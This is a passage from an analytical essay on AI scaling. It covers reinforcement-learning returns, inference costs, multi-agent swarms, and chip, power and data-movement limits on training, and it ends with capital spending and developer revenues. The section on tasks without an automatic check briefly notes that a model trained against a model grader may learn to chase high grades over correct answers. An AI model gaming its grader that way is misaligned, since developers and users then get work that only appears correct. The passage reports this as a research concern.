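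One reply is that longer training does add abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The project reported new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), RL lets a model do tasks, including many of METR's, that it could not have done before with any amount of computation at the time of use.

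The two sides disagree less about long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it would never succeed. If RL raises each step to 90%, the chance becomes 12%. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do a task it could not do before. It also succeeds often enough for RL on the whole task to work. RL will struggle where a task needs a step that the base model almost never takes, and a better base model may then be the only remedy. This fits Khatri's finding that the larger model had a higher ceiling.

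### Ord's case that the cheap gains are over

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that both covered about a hundredfold increase. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the reasoning compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 supports this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Straight lines through the two RL charts give roughly 4,000 and 7,000 times, so Ord's figure may be a little high, but RL clearly needs a much larger increase in compute than reasoning does for the same improvement.

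Ord found the same trade-off between RL training and reasoning tokens when comparing finished models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times the RL training of o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many reasoning tokens to match o3's performance. He found a similar threefold gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5.

Ord's explanation is that RL gets very little information from its compute. In pretraining, the model receives a correction at every token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This doesn't translate directly into usefulness, because much of what pretraining teaches is how web pages are worded, while the result in RL shows whether the model succeeded at a task the developer chose. But the shortage of information helps explain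 why RL needs so many attempts.

Scaling up RL was nevertheless very worthwhile at first, because it started so small that a tenfold increase added little to the total cost of training. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL changes that total if pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in total from the row above |
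|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2x |

In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

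Ord combined his exchange rate with estimates of how reasoning compares with pretraining, and calculated that RL would also need roughly a millionfold increase in compute to match one step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For a model like Grok 4, this would take five new data centres for every chip in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

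#### What has happened since

The catch-up argument is hard to dispute. Once RL accounts for about half of training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total, which Epoch AI estimates is growing fivefold a year. By Ord's exchange rate, a fivefold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as using 2.2 times as many reasoning tokens. That is a much smaller gain than early reasoning models got from tenfold increases.

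The exchange rate is more doubtful. Epoch AI objects that Ord reads slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better methods can make RL much more productive. For example, ScaleRL's accuracy rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's early reasoning model. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so its first charts may show an unusually inefficient method. Much of the effort since has gone into extending RL to new subjects.

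The slopes seem to vary widely. If the o1 chart followed Khatri's formula with a start of zero and a ceiling of 100%, B would be about 0.3, compared with 2 for ScaleRL. The comparison is rough because Khatri and colleagues tested a small model on problems similar to those in its training. A steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner, so a better method doesn't guarantee that RL will keep benefiting from more compute for longer.

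Progress after October 2025 does not settle the dispute. METR's time horizons grew faster than before, which a reader of Ord's essay might not have expected. But OpenAI's base models also improved sharply in 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from RL. Ord had not forecast that all progress would stop, and his median date for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* is 2038. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he described gains from compute as steady but "naturally time-limited", because they depend on exponentially growing inputs.

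### Paying for longer reasoning

A reasoning model usually improves by a similar amount each time its developer multiplies the length of its reasoning by the same factor. Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute often raises a model's score on a benchmark from 20% to 80%. This happened with o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on versions of AIME, and with several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Other combinations of model and benchmark do worse or level off below 80%.

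Longer reasoning contributed most of the visible improvement in the first reasoning models. Ord (2025) compared base models with their reasoning versions on three benchmarks and separated the gain at a fixed answer length from the gain due to longer answers. Longer answers accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total. These percentages understate the importance of RL, since the base models could not have made good use of the extra length without it. But the split matters for cost. In one of Ord's examples, RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, while the best results required about 30 times as many tokens per answer.

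Frontier models can therefore be very expensive to run per task. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of o3 wrote about as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old child could do in minutes.

#### Do falling prices remove the burden?

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new abilities are often expensive per task at first, but doubts that they stay expensive. It compares two models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate,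 a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

Costs are falling as chips get cheaper, software uses them better, and models learn to reason more concisely. Developers also cut costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which is called *distillation*. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs may be falling more slowly than they appear to be. A model may also need some minimum size to be a capable agent, however good its training.

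Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Ord studies the newest abilities, and the models in his analysis of METR's tasks were all at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI studies how the cost of an ability changes after it first appears. Its figures are a good answer to Ord for users who can wait a year or two, but a weaker answer to the question of whether the frontier will slow down.

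If all the savings applied to frontier models, developers could use 5 to 10 times as much inference compute each year for the same money. On a benchmark like AIME, where a tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points, that would add about 21 to 30 points a year in the middle of the curve. But a frontier developer has no better model to distil from, and if only the 49% annual improvement in chips carried over, the gain would be about 5 points a year. The true figure is probably in between, and developers can exceed it by spending more per task as long as the result is worth the price. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that even the initial costs should be compared with what a person would charge, and $50,000 may be cheap for work that would take a team of specialists several months.

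### Many agents at once

A single chain of reasoning takes a long time to write and eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once. Ord notes that this limit is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond it, the model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work, and he guesses that further reasoning then helps a little less. Running many copies in parallel avoids the delay and may help with the limit, although the copies also have to send one another summaries.

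The simplest version is to make independent attempts and keep any that pass a check. If each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000, so going on to 100,000 adds almost nothing. But a benchmark contains problems of many difficulties. If about as many have a success rate near one in 1,000 as near one in 100 or one in 10,000, each tenfold increase in attempts solves a similar number of new problems. The gains largely stop once most of the remaining problems are ones that the model never solves.

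Agents can also divide work and communicate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that systems of several agents would become nearly ubiquitous, and that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying the company now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The run used about 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours, according to Naam.

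#### Naam's evidence of diminishing returns

In October 2026 Naam argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from this success. More agents can solve a problem sooner, but he finds that they add little to the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and if it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. He thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams show worse returns than any such power law. At best, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount, and in some cases each doubling adds less than the one before. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he would like more data.

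Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 mostly support him. Understanding AI reports that results improved most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Ord has estimated how well swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol divide their work, using an economists' formula in which N workers work N^λ times as fast as one. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to its value for human teams. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent and use 4 to 10 times as much compute for the same job.

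Studies of agents without special training for teamwork are less favourable still. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four models and five kinds of team. A single agent with the same compute as a team almost always did at least as well, because agents lose information when they pass work to one another. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cari aziende, più agenti IA non garantiscono risultati migliori* reports on a Google and MIT study of 180 configurations, in which adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* covers research by NTT and Harvard that also found an optimal range, beyond which groups may split into camps.

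#### Results on hard problems

The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence of the underlying model's ability than of the returns to adding copies of it. It looks like a counterexample to Naam because a swarm of agents solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. But Brown told an interviewer that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the model. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, though OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive.

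A better counterexample is a paper that Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that teams of agents scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team succeeded. If this result holds more widely, Naam is wrong that teams mostly provide speed. So far, though, the evidence comes from a few tasks, and the advantage was largest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

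On present evidence, adding agents can finish a divisible task sooner but does little to compensate for a weak model. At any given time, the returns from adding agents diminish steeply, but better models and training can improve results for groups of every size. Brown said that earlier reasoning models worked badly in groups because they had learned to think alone, and training for teamwork is still new.

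### Tasks without an automatic check

All these methods work best when a program can recognise a good answer. RL needs a score for every attempt, and a training run may include millions of attempts. Running attempts in parallel requires some way to choose between them. If 1,000 agents each propose a business strategy and one proposal is excellent, somebody still has to find it. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Longer reasoning depends less on checking answers at the time of use, but models mostly learned to reason well on tasks whose answers could be checked.

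Learning from a long task can take a lot of computation, even if the result is checkable. A program can score a short calculation in a fraction of a second, but an attempt at a month-long project may need days of computation before there is anything to score. So as developers move to longer tasks, they get fewer results to learn from per unit of RL compute, unless they can also score the intermediate steps.

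Ord thinks reinforcement learning (RL) has made benchmarks less representative of general ability than they were before reasoning models. Pretraining improved models at almost everything people write about. RL mostly improves them at tasks that have verifiable rewards and that AI companies care enough about to train on, and benchmarks often measure these tasks.

How far the gains carry over to other work is an open question. Khatri and colleagues found that RL on one set of mathematics problems also improved a model's results on AIME, though this is transfer within a single subject. With small batches of problems, however, the model kept improving on problems like those in its training while its results on outside benchmarks stagnated. Larger models, larger batches and longer reasoning all seemed to help transfer, but the researchers left a full study to others.

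Evidence from subjects further from mathematics and programming is mixed. Models remain weak on METR's judgement tasks, although newer ones do better on one of them. Developers can also extend RL to subjects without automatic checks by having another model grade each attempt against written criteria, but the model being trained may then learn to write answers that get high grades instead of correct ones. A programming task with thorough tests leaves much less room for this. Unless training in mathematics and programming transfers better to other work, or graders become more reliable, developers could keep getting good returns in those two subjects while progress on less checkable work is much slower.

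## Chips, electricity and time: physical limits on training runs

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Physical limits probably leave room for a run several hundred times larger by about 2030, and companies have so far built chips and data centres faster than forecasters expected in 2024. Growth could still slow before then, because power plants, grid connections and memory factories take years to build and developers need far more of them each year.

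### How fast compute is growing

Most of the available measurements come from Epoch AI, including the two energy figures below, which are from its *AI energy use*. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | 5 months |
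| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Computation per dollar | 1.5x | 20 months |
| Computation per unit of energy | 1.4x | 25 months |

These rates are consistent with one another. A data centre with 2.3 times the electrical power and chips that are 1.4 times as energy-efficient has about 3.2 times the computing power. If runs also become 1.4 times as long each year, training compute grows about 4.6-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Growth would then fall to about 3.3-fold a year unless developers combined several sites or used more of each one.

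Growth in computing performance at single sites has not slowed so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### What a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take

Suppose a developer wants to do a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days. Its chips can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40% of that in practice, partly because they spend time waiting for data. Each chip therefore does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

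10²⁸ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.16 million chips

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, gives an idea of the power these chips would need. It has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts (MW), or about 630 watts per H100. If the chips in the example reach their speed at 16-bit precision, each equals 2.5 H100s and would need about 1,580 watts. Together they would need 1.8 gigawatts (GW), and cooling and other overheads would bring the total to between 2.2 and 2.6 GW. That is roughly three times the average power use of the city of San Diego, which is about 0.8 GW.

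No single site can do this yet. The largest by power is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, with 1.04 GW for computing hardware. Colossus 2 could finish the run in a little over six months if it did nothing else. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have about 2.3 GW by mid-2028, enough to finish in 100 days. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve the chips and power needed, because an H100 performs twice as many operations a second at that precision.

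### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated in 2024 how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
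| Delays in moving data | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI considered these limits along with the supply of training data and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

In 2024, a limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP seemed to leave enough room for training compute to keep growing at its existing rate until 2030, because Epoch AI assumed fourfold growth a year. At fivefold growth a year from Grok 4, developers would reach that limit in early 2029. Growth could therefore continue at the faster rate until 2030 only if supply grows faster than Epoch AI assumed, as it has so far.

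### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needed 1,700 watts including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's.

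Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

That projection implied that North American AI capacity would grow 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that global AI capacity reached 30 GW in late 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country had more than twice the capacity projected for all of North America. This comparison is rough, since another Epoch AI projection starts from a US baseline of only 5 GW.

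If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW for computing by mid-2028, but the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks will have about 2.3 GW. Epoch AI counts a site only once construction has started, so companies could still close some of the gap. They have little time, though, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

Developers could get round the limits of a single site by connecting several. Each site would process part of a batch of training data, and the sites would exchange their adjustments to the model once per batch. Epoch AI calculated that synchronising data centres around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop would take about 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could adjust the model 240 million times, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Sending the data takes longer than the signal's travel time. The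 adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds to pass through one large network switch, but developers can shorten this by installing many switches side by side. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a 10 GW run could work across a dozen sites, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supply the processor with data quickly. Joining them requires *advanced packaging*, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does for Nvidia. In 2024 packaging and HBM limited output more than the processors did. Epoch AI estimated that two million of Nvidia's H100 chips would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for processors of that generation. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts of growth in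 HBM supply ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's output, so manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that they had delivered roughly 15 million by late 2025. If the number delivered grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million around the end of 2027. Much of this growth comes from more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

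#### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory has been harder to get since late 2025. Manufacturers had expanded production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) partly by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory for computers and phones, and both kinds became scarce. SK Hynix, the leading HBM producer, said in October 2025 that it had sold its output for 2026. Two months later Micron announced it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand so that it could supply larger customers. The market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to nearly double in the first quarter of 2026. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but new factories take years to add much output.

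The shortage has not clearly slowed the growth of compute. Epoch AI finds that growth in newly sold computing power fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

#### How much one run can take

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales, which can continue only if the largest run uses a growing share of the world's chips. If Grok 4's training had lasted 100 days at 40% utilization, it would have needed about 145,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of those delivered by late 2025. If runs stayed the same length while training compute grew fivefold a year and chip supply grew 2.5-fold, this share would double every year and reach 20% in early 2030.

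No AI company has that many chips to spare for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. It also found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. On average, each company could therefore devote about 3% of the world's compute to training. That leaves room for only about a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. After that, the companies would have to obtain a larger share of the world's chips or use fewer for customers and experiments. Both are possible, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for inference seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

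Once the largest run's share stops rising, training compute will grow only 2.5-fold a year, and each tenfold increase will take 30 months instead of 17.

### Moving data between chips

Adding chips to a training run also becomes less useful as the run gets larger, because the chips have to exchange more data for each operation. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated that a three-month run on H100s begins to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and becomes impossible at about 2 × 10³¹.

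Most of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers, and developers divide each multiplication among many chips. If eight chips each multiply grids half as wide and half as tall, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but needs a quarter of the data, or twice as much data per operation. An H100 chip can do about 299 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. If the grids it multiplies have fewer than about 900 rows and columns, it spends part of its time waiting for data. Connections between servers are slower than a chip's own memory, so they can cause delays even with larger grids.

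Beyond this point, extra chips still help, but each one adds less. In one typical case, efficiency is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do only four times as much work.

The absolute limit comes from operations that have to happen in order. The model must finish one batch and adjust its parameters before it starts the next. Within each batch, the data passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer requires four multiplications in sequence, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. With 100 layers, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8,600 trillion tokens. The standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter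 then gives:

6 × (430 trillion parameters) × (8,600 trillion tokens) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

This would take more than 20 times the effective stock of public human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so a developer would run short of data long before reaching this limit.

#### What could raise the limits

If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027, about when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected. They calculated how far several improvements would extend the range in which chips remain efficient.

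| Change to H100 clusters | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ |
| Links between all chips as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

Nvidia has already extended fast links from eight chips in an H100 server to 72 in later systems. Connecting every chip in a large data centre this way would be much harder, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that doing so while also cutting delays to a tenth might be unrealistic.

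Larger batches help more because a developer can divide each one among more chips and needs fewer batches in total. But beyond a *critical batch size*, additional tokens barely improve each adjustment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that ten times the training compute multiplies this size by about 1.5. DeepSeek's researchers had reported a factor of about 2.1, and that difference alone explains the last row of the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the faster rate optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, although little research shows how much performance they would lose.

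Developers can also train for longer. The absolute limit on a run's size rises with the square of its duration, so a nine-month run could be nine times larger than a three-month run. These calculations apply to pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute on separate attempts at tasks, which need less communication between chips.

### Why lead times slow growth

A shortage can slow training long before the world runs out of electricity or materials. The times below are from the 2024 forecast, except the figure for gigawatt data centres, which comes from Epoch AI's latest data.

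| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer, from order to delivery | Up to 2 years |
| Gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |
| Power station of over 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Wait to connect a new US power plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

Epoch AI starts timing a data centre when land clearing or construction begins, so the two years leave out any earlier work to find a site, obtain permits and arrange power.

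These delays matter because demand grows while a project is under way. The power needed to train the largest models has doubled each year. At that rate, a company ordering power that will arrive in two years must plan for four times its present needs, or 32 times if the project takes five years. If it orders too little, it has to wait for the next project. If waiting for equipment stretched the doubling time for the largest site's power from ten months to 16, that power would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, even with no final limit near.

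Developers can avoid some of the delay by paying for faster options. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, while a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt to build. Even expensive electricity therefore adds fairly little to the cost of a data centre. By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. That is a good argument against a permanent shortage of electricity, but it is less convincing about delays, because gas plants still need turbines and pipelines, and developers can't get a transformer immediately by paying more.

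#### Grid restrictions in 2026

Some grid operators have begun to attach conditions to new connections. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, including Virginia, the world's largest hub for data centres. Its December 2025 auction for generating capacity in 2027–28 fell about 6.6 GW short of the reliability target. The next month, PJM's board set out a plan under which large new users would bring their own generation or accept earlier cuts when supply is tight. In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator require large users to reduce their demand in an emergency if they connect from 2026 onwards.

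Developers can still build new data centres under these rules, but they must choose between accepting occasional interruptions and paying for their own generators or batteries, which can add another wait. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects compute to keep growing exponentially to 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### How much better chips can get

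Better chips let developers do more training with the same money and electricity. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how efficient conventional chips could become, based on the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and send signals along wires. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, reaching that level would take about 16 years. But their estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, and some parts of training may need greater precision.

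Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for work on low-precision computing, is much more pessimistic. He argued in December 2025 that GPU performance per dollar had peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time features such as lower precision. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of an H100, and moving to 4 bits can double speed again on chips designed for it, but few further halvings are possible. Dan Fu, another researcher in efficient computing, replied that developers still use chips inefficiently and that models did not yet reflect what the newest hardware could do.

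Recent data show that chips are still improving quickly, but Dettmers could be right that some of the easiest gains will not recur. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Counting only arithmetic also misses improvements in memory and communication. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

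*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that scaling that once took about six years would take another 20 to 25. If growth of fivefold a year became four times slower, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, which is almost exactly the rate at which computation per dollar is now improving. Growth would therefore slow by about that much if developers' budgets levelled off. Limits on chips, power and data movement could slow growth before 2030, but they do not seem tight enough to slow it that much on their own.

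## Whether spending can keep growing

Larger budgets have supplied about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation has supplied the rest. Budgets cannot grow faster than the economy for long. At its present growth rate, the capital spending of four American companies would exceed a tenth of US output in 2029. Investors have already begun to worry, because in 2026 most of these companies started to spend more than their businesses bring in.

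### Larger budgets and cheaper computation

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year and computation per dollar 49% a year. If so, the cost of the largest training run must have grown about 3.4-fold a year (5/1.49). Because growth rates multiply, the contributions of cheaper computation and bigger budgets should be compared using logarithms. Cheaper computation accounts for 25% of the growth in compute (ln 1.49/ln 5) and bigger budgets for 75%. With the older hardware figure of 1.3x, the budget share rises to 84%. This share includes spending on longer runs, since each extra day of computing costs money.

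The cost of a training run cannot keep growing 3.4-fold a year for long. If a run cost $1 billion in 2026, the equivalent run would cost about $430 billion in 2031 and $1.4 trillion in 2032.

### When spending would outgrow the economy

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, much of which goes on chips and data centres. This spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and the companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The midpoint, $730 billion, is 2.3% of US output if that output is about $32 trillion. The table is based on US output growing 5% a year, including inflation.

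| Annual growth in capital spending | Share of US output in 2028 | Share in 2030 | First year above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4x | 23% | 239% | 2028 |
| 84% | 7% | 22% | 2029 |
| 60% | 5% | 12% | 2030 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 5% | 2033 |

All private investment in the United States, including houses and factories, is a little under a fifth of output. Spending that grew at the 84% rate would exceed that share by 2030. An error of $2 trillion in the estimate of current output would not change the first three dates. US output is only a point of comparison, because the four companies also build abroad and other companies build too.

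The top row shows what would happen if capital spending grew as fast as the cost of the largest run. Capital spending has never grown that fast over this period. Training compute has grown faster than capital spending only because the largest runs have used a rising share of the world's chips.

The research firm TrendForce already expects growth in capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies to slow from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The limit on spending would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, but that growth would have to come within a few years.

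### Paying for the data centres

Until recently the largest companies could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates from company filings that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarters, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft generated enough cash from its operations to cover its spending. Further growth in spending has to come from rising profits, reserves or outside money.

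The companies are raising a lot of outside money. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave the companies $163 billion short of cash. Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

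The five companies have also signed contracts for years ahead. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts their future commitments at over $3 trillion, of which about $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started. The total also includes things other than data centres, such as content licences. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, as UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a marked increase in 2027.

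### Developers' revenue and losses

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before its public share sale, gives the clearest view of a leading developer's finances. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but half-year and quarterly figures are normally not fully audited. The 2025 figures below come from Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* and reached the press before Anthropic made the filing public. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figure comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

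| | Revenue | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of over $8 billion | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Loss of $0.69 billion | Interim accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion | Interim accounts |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion a year, annualised | Not public | One unnamed source |

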